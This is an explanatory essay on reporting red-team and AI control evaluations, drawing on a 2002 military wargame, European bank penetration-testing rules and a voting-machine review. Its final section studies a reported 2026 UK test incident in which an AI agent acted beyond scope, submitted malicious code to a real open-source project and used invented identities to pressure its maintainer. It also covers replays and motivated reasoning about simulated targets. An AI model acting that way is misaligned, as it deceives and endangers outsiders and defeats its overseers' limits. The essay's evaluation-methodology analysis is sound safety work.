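The official report ran to 752 pages and became public about a decade later. In its opening summary, U.S. Joint Forces Command called the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Elsewhere, in a passage Zenko quotes, the command conceded that the red team's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting had "ensured a blue team operational victory". Someone who read only the summary would have gotten nearly the opposite impression.

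### The organizers' defense

Kernan had good reasons for some of the restrictions. The transport planes were available for only 36 hours, and real troops were waiting to board them. He said that in a real war, commanders would have waited for chemical contamination to clear or landed somewhere else, but the exercise had neither the time nor the space. An unnamed officer quoted by Dawn said that you can't stop the entire game when one side gets too clever.

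This is a reasonable defense of refloating the fleet, since ending the game at the first defeat would have wasted the remaining weeks. But it doesn't justify counting the later results as a success for the concepts, because the controllers had removed much of what might have made the concepts fail.

Kernan's account also weakens the evidence from the famous attack on the fleet, because the red team won with two large advantages that nobody had meant to give it. First, the live ships had to stay in approved sea lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved its fleet to match. The Navy would normally have kept its ships over the horizon, where their defenses had more time to work. Second, the simulated ships' self-defense systems had started shooting at commercial traffic, so the controllers had turned them off.

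People usually tell the story without them. Jones mentions neither in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the article that made the memorandum widely known. Jones also reports that US forces could initiate combat but red forces could not, a rule the memorandum records for land forces during the night shift.

Van Riper's memorandum contains a partial check on the result. The organizers discovered that a fault in the simulation had prevented the blue fleet from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer then reassessed the damage without counting hits from those missiles, and found that the fleet would have lost only one fewer ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. But the officer didn't move the fleet back over the horizon, and nobody knows how many ships would have survived there.

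### What the handbooks ask for

Organizers should decide at the outset whether an event is meant to explore a problem, test something or train people. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) quotes 1966 advice from Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College about games for training and games for analysis: "it is better to point the game towards but one of those objectives". Millennium Challenge combined an experiment with a live exercise, and Kernan thought much of the dispute arose because Van Riper had judged the experiment as an exercise. Stating the purpose prevents readers from treating successful training as a successful test or, in AI, treating a search for faults as a verdict on the safeguards.

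The organizers should also list their assumptions and their artificialities, meaning the known departures from reality that they built into the event. The US emergency agency FEMA includes a heading for "Assumptions and Artificialities" in its standard templates for exercise manuals, so participants learn about them before play begins. Kernan explained at his briefing, for example, that propaganda takes longer to work than the exercise lasted, so the controllers had to guess its eventual effect. Listing such conditions makes them harder to leave out of later summaries. Van Riper's list is more useful than a bare one because it also estimates how much each artificiality mattered. He judged the lack of independent news reporting in the game to be minor, so readers can concentrate on the restrictions that he thought decided the outcome.

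A report should also record the umpires' rulings and the reasons for them. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* advises that "capturing the results and the reasoning behind the results is critical to every wargame". In Millennium Challenge, the umpires ruled that the red team had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper recorded this ruling and the reason for it, which was that the blue team needed a minimum number of ships to continue. Without that reason, a reader might have taken the four ships as an estimate of the damage the attack would really have done.

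AI evaluators make similar rulings when they decide whether an ambiguous attempt counts. Suppose the evaluators in the invented evaluation with 24 successes in 200 attempts disqualify eight of the successes because the red team copied only part of the file. The success rate falls from 12 to 8 percent. Either figure may be reasonable, depending on whether part of the file would be useful to an attacker, but the reader has to know about the ruling to judge.

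The red team should file its own account, because the people who run a test often want its subject to do well. NATO Allied Command Transformation expects players to explain their decisions for the analysis. Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge both worked on red teaming for Millennium Challenge 2002. Their War on the Rocks article, *Six Rules for Wargaming*, argues that the people who develop a concept should not run the game that tests it or the analysis, and compares doing so to letting students grade their own tests. In the 2002 exercise, they write, staff from the concepts office oversaw the red team, the blue team and the control cell.

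A red team's account can also be one-sided. Van Riper complained that the blue team had made almost no use of propaganda or other information operations. The controllers later told him that there had been many such operations, but that for some reason the messages had never reached the red team. Readers therefore need both accounts, preferably at the same time. In this case they waited about ten years for the official report and nearly 22 for the memorandum.

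Finally, organizers should present what they learned as insight rather than prediction. NATO Allied Command Transformation writes that wargames "are not predictive" and are "not validation tools by themselves". The *Wargaming Handbook* (2023) from CICDE, the French joint doctrine center, gives the same warning about prediction. One game can reveal a possibility that nobody had considered, such as a mass attack by missiles and small boats on a fleet close to shore. Analysts need other methods to learn how likely the attack is to succeed or whether the Navy could prevent it.

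### Playing the game again under different assumptions

A single game can't show how much its result depended on the players, on luck or on the organizers' assumptions. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends running similar scenarios with different participants. Changing the assumptions between games also shows which ones affect the result.

*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The CSIS team played the game 24 times. Its base scenario used the assumptions the team considered most likely, and other scenarios changed some of them, such as whether American aircraft could operate from bases in Japan. The report gives separate outcomes for the base, pessimistic and optimistic scenarios. The invasion failed in most games, with heavy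 losses on every side, but China won when Taiwan fought alone.

The share of games that China lost can't be read as the probability that an invasion would fail, because the team chose how often to play each scenario. If the team had played more games in which Taiwan fought alone, China would have won a larger share, although nothing about the real world would have changed. The results for each scenario don't have this problem, so a reader who thinks the United States would stay out can look at that scenario and ignore the others.

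Headlines tend to merge the scenarios again. In March 2021 Yahoo News reported on a US Air Force wargame under a headline that began, "We're going to lose fast". The designers had given the American side a very hard start, with a Chinese biological attack on US bases and warships, followed by an invasion of Taiwan under cover of a military exercise. The headline quoted an Air Force general, Clinton Hinote, but left out his condition that the United States would lose fast if its military didn't change course. A month later, Defense News reported that the American side had repelled the invasion in this game, with the help of weapons that the Air Force didn't yet have.

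A loss in a hard wargame scenario, like a breach in a control evaluation that favors the attackers, can show what to fix. But it gives little information about how an average war would go.

### Scoring against a defined threat

The mock attacks that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs at American nuclear power plants are much closer to a test. At least once every three years, a trained team stages one at each plant, trying to disable enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel while the plant's guards try to stop them. The commission judges the defense against the design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a plant must be able to repel. Much of that description is secret, but the plant and the inspectors both know it, so neither can change the standard after seeing the result.

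The commission's annual reports to Congress have also had a category for "indeterminate" exercises, in which inspectors couldn't tell whether the defense was effective because of serious problems with the exercise itself. Control evaluators could use the same category if, for example, a monitor crashes halfway through a series of attacks, instead of awarding the affected runs to one side.

These exercises are also artificial in some ways. Plants know the dates in advance, partly because a second set of guards has to protect the real plant during the mock attack. Passing shows only that a plant can repel attackers no more capable than the official threat description assumes. In 2006 GAO criticized the commission's process for revising that description because it gave the appearance that some changes were based on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, rather than on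 an assessment of what terrorists might do. A developer that writes the threat model for its own control evaluation could likewise choose an attacker it can beat.

### Evidence that the rules work

Most of the support for these rules comes from professional experience. In *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), Weuve, Perla and colleagues cataloged the ways professional wargames fail. They began by recalling games that had gone wrong and arrived at 21 types of failure in five groups. They then reorganized the catalog around the parts of a game, such as its objectives, scenario, rules and analysis, so designers could check each part in turn. They describe their approach as "not, strictly speaking, scientific".

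A catalog like this is a useful checklist, but it can't show how common each failure is or whether checking for it helps. Finding out would require comparing similar games run with and without the rules. The closest evidence is the randomized trial of health press releases, in which assigning more careful wording had only small effects on the news.

The success stories have a different weakness, because they come from a handbook meant to encourage wargaming. The UK Ministry of Defence had little reason to dwell on games that prepared officers for the wrong war. Its handbook quotes Admiral Nimitz, who said in 1950 that American officers had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. Nimitz was well placed to know, and his remark still supports playing a game many times under different assumptions.

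Millennium Challenge shows that having a rule isn't enough. McHugh's advice to choose one main purpose was 36 years old by then. There had also been a warning the previous year, when Van Riper led the red team in the Unified Vision exercise. The controllers told him that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the blue commander had never known where they were. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next exercise would be honest and allow free play, but nobody outside the command could enforce that promise.

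### What changes when the attacker is a model

Some of the handbooks' advice assumes human players. NATO Allied Command Transformation doesn't count an event as a wargame if an automated system makes the decisions. Wargamers are modest about their results largely because people are hard to replace and can't forget what they learned in the previous game. AI evaluators can start a model afresh hundreds of times at little cost, so they can measure a success rate under fixed conditions. A carefully measured 12 percent is therefore more than an "insight". The warning against prediction still applies to anyone who uses that figure to forecast what will happen in ordinary use.

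When a test is easy to repeat, organizers also lose the best excuse for what happened in 2002. Kernan said that he would have preferred to do much of the work in simulation, where organizers can stop, reset and try again without wasting the troops' time. Most control evaluations already work this way. If the red team wins early, the evaluators can record the result, restore the system and begin a separate set of runs with different rules. Because no troops or aircraft are kept waiting, they rarely need to change the rules partway through and report everything as one test.

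A thousand runs under one set of assumptions cover only one scenario. CSIS learned more about how much its assumptions mattered from 24 games than it could have from a thousand games of the base scenario.

Umpires' rulings are also harder to record at this scale. Nobody will write out the reasoning behind hundreds of scores, and often another AI model assigns them. The evaluators can instead publish the scoring instructions, have people check a sample that includes the borderline cases, and list every score a person overruled.

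The rule that the red team should give its own account is the hardest to apply to control evaluations. A model can write an account, but its explanation of why it chose an attack may be wrong. If the attacker is the untrusted model itself, it might also have a reason to mislead the evaluators. Complete records of what the model did are more reliable, though they won't show an attack that the setup prevented it from trying. Van Riper knew which weapons the organizers had taken away from him, and he complained about it in writing. In a control evaluation, the people who direct the attacking model are likely to know which attacks the setup prevented, so they should be able to publish their objections without the developer's approval.

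## Reporting rules from penetration testing

European financial regulators have a rule specifically for reporting help given to attackers, so it is closer to what control evaluators need than the wargamers' lists of artificialities are. The rule comes from penetration testing, in which an organization hires specialists to attack its computer systems. Much of what these testers do would be a crime without the owner's permission, so both sides agree in writing beforehand on what the testers may attack and how.

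The scope lists the systems that the testers may attack, and the rules of engagement set the methods they may use. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, lists actions that a bank's contract with its testers should forbid in its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), including blackmail, bribing or threatening employees, and uncontrolled changes to data. A real gang might do all of these, so the bans on them count among the red team's handicaps.

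The two sides also agree on where the attack starts. In some tests the attackers begin with only what the public can see. In others they begin with access, such as an ordinary employee's login, because the client assumes that someone will get in eventually and wants to know what they could do next. The client may also give the testers inside information, which makes it a "grey box" test rather than a "black box" one. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a handbook for testing financial institutions, limits this information to what an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or moral constraints. Control evaluators could use the same limit, with the guarded model as the attacker.

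### The European leg-up rule

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires many of the most important banks and other financial institutions to undergo a red-team test, normally at least every three years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. These tests cover the institution's people and procedures as well as its technology, whereas ordinary penetration tests often examine a single system in isolation. The testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach agreed targets called flags, and the defenders don't know that a test is under way.

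The regulation allows a leg-up, which it defines as assistance or information that lets the testers continue an attack "where they are not able to advance on their own" and no other reasonable alternative exists. Too little time or too few resources can justify one. The leg-up might be information about a target or access, such as a connection to the internal network.

Any leg-up for the testers has to come from the control team, the small group that manages the test for the institution and keeps it secret from the defenders. The public authority overseeing the test must also agree. The testers plan for most leg-ups before the attack begins by describing each route they expect to take, the help they might need and the deadline for receiving it. The control team and the authority's test managers can approve others later.

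The ECB advises against two kinds of leg-up, which are handing over the flags and disabling security controls.

The European Commission specifies what the main documents must contain. The table shows what each has to include about leg-ups.

| Document | Who writes it | Required information about leg-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Red team test plan | The testers | Possible leg-ups for each expected route, with deadlines |
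| Red team test report | The testers | Leg-ups granted |
| Test summary report | The tested institution | Leg-ups used |
| Attestation | The authority | None |

The attestation certifies that the test took place as the law requires. It gives the dates and the functions tested, but it doesn't have to mention leg-ups or whether the testers reached any flags, so a customer who sees a bank's attestation may not learn how well the bank did.

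The defenders also write a report, as the wargaming handbooks would recommend. The testers have four weeks after the attack ends to submit their report, and the defenders have ten weeks. The defenders list which of the testers' actions they detected, with supporting log entries, so the authority can compare the two accounts while everyone still remembers what happened.

A leg-up also has an advantage over help given at the start, because the testers first have to try without it. Evaluators who wait until the red team is stuck learn something about how it performs with and without help from a single test, though the test takes longer.

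Suppose the red team in the invented evaluation, which succeeded in 24 of 200 attempts, had received the monitor's instructions only when it got stuck. If 6 of the successes came before this help and 18 came after it, the evaluators should report both numbers, because the overall rate of 12 percent doesn't show how many successes came without help. The success rate without help would be at least 3 percent, since some of the attempts that received help might have succeeded anyway.

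The reason for a leg-up matters too. According to the ECB, testers may need one because they have run out of time or because the institution has successfully protected itself. Only the second is evidence that a defense worked, so a log entry such as "access granted in week six" should also include the reason.

### What a board reads

The regulation also requires testers to report the attacks that failed and the flags they didn't reach. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) repeats these requirements and adds others. Testers should state how skilled an attacker needed to be. For example, they may have been playing a foreign government when an intermediate hacker with existing tools could have done the same. They should also describe the impact each weakness would have had without the test's limits.

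The ECB wants testers to mention leg-ups in the summary for senior managers, which they should write in plain language. Directors may read nothing else, and Millennium Challenge showed how much a summary can differ from the full report. Below is an invented summary for a bank's board. The first paragraph is what the directors might have read without these rules, and the second contains what the rules add.

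> Over 12 weeks, testers playing a criminal gang took control of the bank's payment system. They sent a test payment of one euro without setting off an alarm. The testers spent the first five weeks trying to enter the bank's network from outside, but the bank's defenses stopped them. In week six, the bank gave them an employee's laptop and login so that the test could continue. They then reached the payment system in nine days, using tools that anyone can download. They never reached the customer database. They believe they could have sent up to €40 million in a day without the limits of the test.

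A director who read only the first paragraph would probably think that a gang could break in from the internet, and might vote to spend money on keeping intruders out. The second paragraph suggests a more urgent problem inside the network, where a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen laptop could reach the payment system in little more than a week. The five weeks of failed attempts from outside are mildly reassuring, although a real gang could have kept trying for longer.

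Of these additions, the leg-up makes the result less alarming, but the low level of skill required and the €40 million make it more alarming. In its *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025), the ECB also asks the tested institution to highlight strong controls that the testers couldn't get past, which here would include whatever protected the customer database.

The testers sent only one euro, so the summary presents the €40 million as something they believed. The ECB asks testers to extrapolate like this, but it describes the analysis behind such estimates as preliminary and based on judgment. A board should be able to tell which results the testers achieved and which they inferred.

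### How a severity score records preconditions

Penetration testers often rate individual flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The basic score in version 3.1 includes what an attacker needs before using the flaw. For a flaw whose damage stays within the system that contains it, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

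score = impact + exploitability

Impact measures the possible damage to the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. Exploitability measures how easily an attacker could use the flaw:

exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user involvement

Each factor takes a preset value that depends on the flaw. The privileges factor is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account, 0.62 if an ordinary account is enough, and 0.27 if the attacker needs high privileges, such as an administrator's. The access factor is 0.85 if the attacker can use the flaw over a network and 0.55 if the attacker needs local access, such as being logged in to the machine.

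The table applies the formula to a flaw that could do the greatest possible damage, is easy to exploit and doesn't depend on anyone else's mistake.

| What the attacker needs | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network connection | 5.873 | 3.887 | 9.8 |
| A network connection and high privileges | 5.873 | 1.235 | 7.2 |
| Local access and high privileges | 5.873 | 0.799 | 6.7 |

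Requiring high privileges cuts a flaw's exploitability by about two thirds but lowers its total score by only about a quarter, because the impact stays the same. A reader who sees only the total can therefore miss this precondition. A flaw that anyone on the internet could use to do limited damage scores 7.3, almost the same as one that gives an administrator complete control. The individual ratings, which analysts write next to the score in a short code, show the difference.

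The score depends on what an attacker needs to exploit the flaw, not on what the testers were given. If testers who start with an administrator's password find a flaw that any visitor could use, the privileges factor is still 0.85. If they steal the password themselves and find a flaw that only an administrator can use, the factor is 0.27. Control evaluators could similarly record whether each successful attack needs the monitor's instructions or repeated attempts, so that readers can tell which of the red team's advantages the attack used.

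Even a complete record of preconditions doesn't show how likely an attack is, and neither does the basic score. The score leaves out how many people want to attack the system, how many already hold the necessary privileges, and whether anyone is monitoring it. A flaw scoring 6.7 could be more dangerous at a company with hundreds of careless administrators than one scoring 9.8 on a machine that the company keeps disconnected.

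The ECB tells testers they needn't rely on CVSS alone to judge how critical a finding is. They should also consider where the flaw is, how close it is to a critical system, and what an attacker could reach from there.

### California's voting machines

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned a review of the state's electronic voting systems. Red teams organized by the University of California attacked systems from three manufacturers, Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, and defeated security measures on all three. Other teams examined the source code.

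County election officials objected that the testers had unrealistic access. The testers had inside information about the machines and worked in a laboratory, without the seals, locks and poll workers that would protect the machines in an election. Stephen Weir, who headed the state association of election officials, compared this to giving a burglar the keys to your house.

Matt Bishop, the computer scientist who led the red-team work, addressed much of this in his published overview of the results. The teams were meant to test the technology, not the procedures intended to compensate for its weaknesses. They described the conditions an attack would need but didn't estimate how likely it was. Bishop also argued that security shouldn't depend on keeping a system's design secret, because attackers can get secrets through bribery or espionage. He considered the findings a lower bound, since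 the testers had little time and thought they had probably missed other serious flaws.

The objection is weakest for the inside information. Diebold had left source code for its voting machines on an unprotected website, where outsiders found it in 2003, so an attacker might not have needed the state's help to get it.

Physical access is harder to judge. Weir's comparison fits a stranger who has to break into a warehouse, but election workers handle the machines as part of their job. An attack that needs ten minutes alone with a machine may be difficult for a voter but easy for an employee.

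The officials had a stronger argument about procedures. If an attacker has to open a machine's case, a seal that staff check might expose the attack before anyone votes. The review couldn't show how often that would happen, and neither could the existence of the seals, because seals help only if staff notice the damage and know what to do about it. Someone would have had to test the machines and the procedures together to find out.

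Bowen withdrew approval of the systems in August 2007, then reapproved them with conditions, including additional security measures. That was a reasonable response to a list of faults, whether or not anyone believed an attacker had already changed an election.

### A report with no findings

Clients often prefer a report that lists no faults. Include Security's *Misinterpreted* describes clients who worry that any listed vulnerability will drive away their own customers. It also gives several reasons, other than good security, why a test might find little. The scope may have excluded the riskiest parts of the system, or features may not have worked in the test environment. The testers may have had one week for a very large application, lacked the source code, or not been very good.

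The length of a test can greatly affect whether it finds anything. Suppose a system has five serious flaws, and a one-week test has a 20 percent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the testers will find none of the flaws 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, of the time. If a longer test has a 60 percent chance of finding each flaw, the testers will miss all five only about 1 percent of the time. A client who wants a clean report therefore has an incentive to buy the shorter test.

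Include Security concludes that you learn less from such a report than from a thorough test in which testers found real vulnerabilities and explained them clearly. The company sells thorough tests, so it benefits from this conclusion, but you don't have to trust the company to accept its argument. It also notes that some clean reports are good news, for example when testers have repeatedly examined an application that has changed little.

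Readers can distinguish these cases only if the report describes the search. A useful report with no findings would list what the testers tried, how far each attempt got, what stopped it and which parts of the system they never examined. A control evaluation in which the red team never succeeded needs the same detail. A red team could truthfully report no successes if the monitor caught all 100 attempts, which is evidence about the monitor, or if the team's software crashed in 60 of them, which mostly isn't.

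### Secrecy, paying clients and the starting plan

Outsiders rarely see whether testers follow these rules. The ECB treats the full red team report as highly confidential because a criminal could use it as instructions, so customers and journalists can't read it. The testers have to use a code name, leave out the institution's name and keep a register of every copy. The institution keeps the report and has to share it with the authority's test manager, or at least let the manager read it on site.

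A report can disclose the help that the attackers received while keeping the details of the attack secret. The ECB asks for a test summary that omits technical details of the weaknesses but still includes the leg-ups. An AI developer could likewise publish the sentence "The red team received the monitor's instructions on day six" without revealing how any attack worked.

The tested bank also chooses and pays the testers, who may worry about being hired again if they embarrass it. European law provides some protection. According to the ECB, the largest banks must use outside testers, and a bank can't hire a firm that the authority's test manager considers unqualified under the rules. The authority also has to approve the test summary, and it can refuse to issue an attestation if the test didn't meet the legal requirements. A developer that runs a control evaluation without an outside authority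 has none of these checks, so readers have to rely more on what it chooses to disclose.

Only some of the reporting rules are binding, even for banks. According to the ECB, only DORA and its technical standards have legal force. A bank's testers must therefore record leg-ups, failed attacks and missed flags, but the rules on reporting how much skill an attacker would actually need, and what the impact would be without the test's limits, come from guidance.

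The leg-up rule is harder to apply to AI tests because it depends on a realistic plan of attack. A leg-up is help with a step that the testers couldn't complete themselves, so it means little unless someone has first worked out where a real attacker would start. Before a European test begins, specialists study which criminals or governments might attack the institution and how. The testers then turn this research into a plan that specifies a type of attacker, a route and a set of flags.

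Without such a plan, a report could truthfully list no leg-ups and still mislead. In the AI Security Institute's April 2026 test, Claude Mythos Preview started with access to the network, yet a log of help given during the attack would have been blank. The institute disclosed the starting access, but a developer that adopted only the leg-up rule wouldn't have to disclose it.

Control evaluators would therefore first need to list what the guarded model would have in ordinary use, including the files it can open, the tools it can run and what it probably knows about its monitors. Anything else the red team had on the first day would count as a starting advantage, and anything it received later would count as a leg-up. Evaluators may have trouble writing this list because they have far fewer real attacks to study than banks do, but a reader who disagreed with it could at least see which assumption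 to challenge.

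## A worked reading of the UK test incident of July 2026

In late July 2026, while the AI Security Institute was measuring how well seven AI models could hack into simulated networks, some of the models began acting against real people and organizations on the internet. The institute had designed the test to measure capability, but the result was also evidence about propensity. A test condition may matter for only one of these, so a reader has to check each finding separately.

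UK AISI's *Incident Report*, posted on August 4, describes 122 attempts that the institute ran to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In each attempt, an AI agent (a model working through many steps on its own) had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

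### The conditions of the test

The institute gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions put the intended route off limits. Nobody told the agents not to act against outsiders. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but didn't explain what the agents could do with the internet.

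Open internet access is no advantage if the attacker is a criminal using an AI model, because criminals have it too. Whether the missing filters are an advantage depends on which customers the reader is considering. The institute wrote that its test conditions don't reflect how developers release these models to the public. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organizations for defensive security work without the classifiers built into the public model, Fable 5, so having no such filters is normal for those customers.

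The faulty instructions handicapped the agents by closing the route the institute meant them to take. The missing prohibition was a gap in the rules of engagement. The institute explained that such prohibitions had not clearly been necessary before for models trained to behave well.

### How the count changes with the denominator

The same incident can yield very different figures.

| Count | Rate | What it covers |
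|---|---|---|
| 19 actions | None | Individual acts outside the permitted scope |
| 10 of 122 runs | 8% | All seven models |
| 9 of 43 runs | 21% | Mythos 5 |
| 1 of 35 runs | 3% | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 0 of 44 runs | 0% | The other five models together |
| 7 of 10 runs | 70% | Mythos 5 trying the forbidden route when the instructions were faulty |

The 19 actions can't easily be turned into a rate, because there is no obvious total to divide them by. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. UK AISI says the actions arose primarily from one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. If that agent had run out of budget a day earlier, the count would have been lower even though the model was no better behaved.

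The 8 percent is an average over models that behaved differently, so it depends on how often the institute ran each one. The 21 percent for Mythos 5 is more informative. Its 95 percent interval is about 10 to 36 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol's runs from almost zero to 15 percent. If both models had the same true rate and the runs were independent, a gap this large would occur only about one time in 50.

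But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's one bad run involved an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. One early decision may have contributed to several of the ten runs, and the true intervals are wider.

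The other five models had no incidents, but they averaged only about nine runs each, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with Mythos 5's 21 percent incident rate would complete nine runs without an incident about one time in eight.

The last row of the table describes a different behavior. XenoSpectrum reports that ten of the Mythos 5 runs had the faulty instructions and that in seven of them the model tried to attack the route the instructions ruled out. The networks on that route were part of the simulation, so the model disobeyed its instructions but did not attack outsiders. Someone who confused these ten runs with the ten that affected real people could easily report that 70 percent of the incidents came from disobeying instructions.

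The rate in these 122 runs is also probably higher than the rate in hacking tests generally, because they came under review after an alarm went off during one of them. By the time of iTnews' report, the institute had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior. A rate for all of those would be misleadingly low, as with Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, if many came from tests that gave models no easy way to reach outsiders.

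Reassuring figures need the same care. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on July 28, but the activity had begun on July 25. The one-hour figure covers only the response and excludes the days when the agents went unnoticed.

### Which findings depended on an advantage

The models reached outsiders only because the institute had connected them to the internet. None of them broke out of the sandbox, so the incident isn't evidence that they could have.

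The deception is different because the task included no instruction to deceive. Internet access let the model write to a stranger, but the model still had to choose to lie. The missing filters don't explain that choice either, since a filter acts on what a model attempts. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) gives this as the reason for switching filters off in a later propensity test. Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged the July behavior immediately. That might have limited how far the attack got, but the model would presumably still have attempted it.

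The difficulty of the task is a more plausible explanation. In the worst run, the faulty instructions had ruled out the intended route, and Mythos 5 turned to outsiders only after its permitted methods had failed. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the overreach somewhat less severe for both reasons. But UK AISI found that in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The fault therefore wasn't necessary for every unsanctioned action, though it may have been for the worst one. People also give AI agents impossible jobs by mistake in ordinary work, so a finding that depends on this condition isn't confined to tests.

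People who had no part in the test stopped the attack. An outside developer opened the suspicious code in a secure environment and warned the maintainers, and one maintainer refused to approve it. The institute wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. "No harm resulted" is accurate, but it is true because those particular developers were careful.

During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", and in August the institute couldn't tell whether the model thought they were characters in the exercise. If it reasonably thought so, its deception is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real people.

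### The October replays

On October 23, the institute and Anthropic each published experiments that restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run. The experiments changed the information the model had and gave it no real internet access.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's version. On a long task, a model produces more text than it can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier work with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16. Another AI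 model simulated the responses to Mythos 5's actions. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 direct questions about the maintainer.

Anthropic replayed the run from several points and edited the transcript in some of the replays. The table gives the results as Bot Mutiny reports them.

| Experimenter | Starting point | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | Just before the model submitted the code | 16 statements that the target was real | Continued in 25 of 25 |
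| Institute | The same | The same, plus a section forbidding the attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |
| Anthropic | Early | None | Began the attack in 83% |
| Anthropic | Early | The model's own reasoning noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late | None | Stopped in 2% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late | The transcript showed that the targets were real developers | Stopped in 5% |

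In the institute's replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was real changed what the model said but made no visible difference to what it did. After about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked when the researchers let it continue the task.

An explicit prohibition made a very large difference. Even allowing for chance, the true rate of continuing was probably at least 86 percent without it and between 3 and 31 percent with it. Three violations in 25 runs are still worrying when the order was so plain. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such rules would often appear in the instructions rather than in a summary of earlier work, so a properly placed prohibition might work better. They also counted a run as "continued" even if the model only prepared for an attack.

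The two sets of replays seem to disagree about whether it helps if the model knows that people could get hurt, perhaps because they started at different points. Anthropic's edit worked before the attack had begun but had almost no effect later, which the company attributes to a kind of "momentum". The institute's replays started after Mythos 5 had decided to submit the code. The edits also differed. Anthropic's early edit put the concern into the model's own reasoning, while the institute supplied facts and left the model to draw the conclusion. A model that has apparently just told itself that its plan could hurt someone is already partway to dropping it. Making the same edit at both points would show whether timing or wording mattered more.

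The 83 percent is consistent with the 9 in 43 because all of Anthropic's replays began partway through a run that had already gone badly. The 83 percent therefore applies only once the model has failed by permitted means and found a tempting lead.

The researchers at the institute also examined why Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers of the models they tested. The most common treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though many human developers use such tools. All the bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that would let the model proceed. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions. They acknowledge that their evidence for training as the cause is indirect, since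 they don't know how Anthropic trained the model and rely heavily on what models write about themselves.

This weakens the defense that Mythos 5 thought it was playing a game. It often said so, but not because the evidence supported it. Models also sometimes suspect a simulation outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed signs of this in 0.76 percent of the company's internal use.

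### Why newer Anthropic models attacked less

One transcript can't show whether the behavior was a fluke, so the institute also built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and gave the model a chance to attack an outsider. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason they gave in their written reasoning when they didn't.

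| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
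| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The 60 percent rate comes from scenarios modeled on an incident, so it doesn't predict what Mythos 5 does in ordinary work. The last column helps explain the zeros. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack was out of bounds, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it wouldn't work, so a more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8 wrote so much that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, and the institute thinks its rate could have been higher in longer tests.

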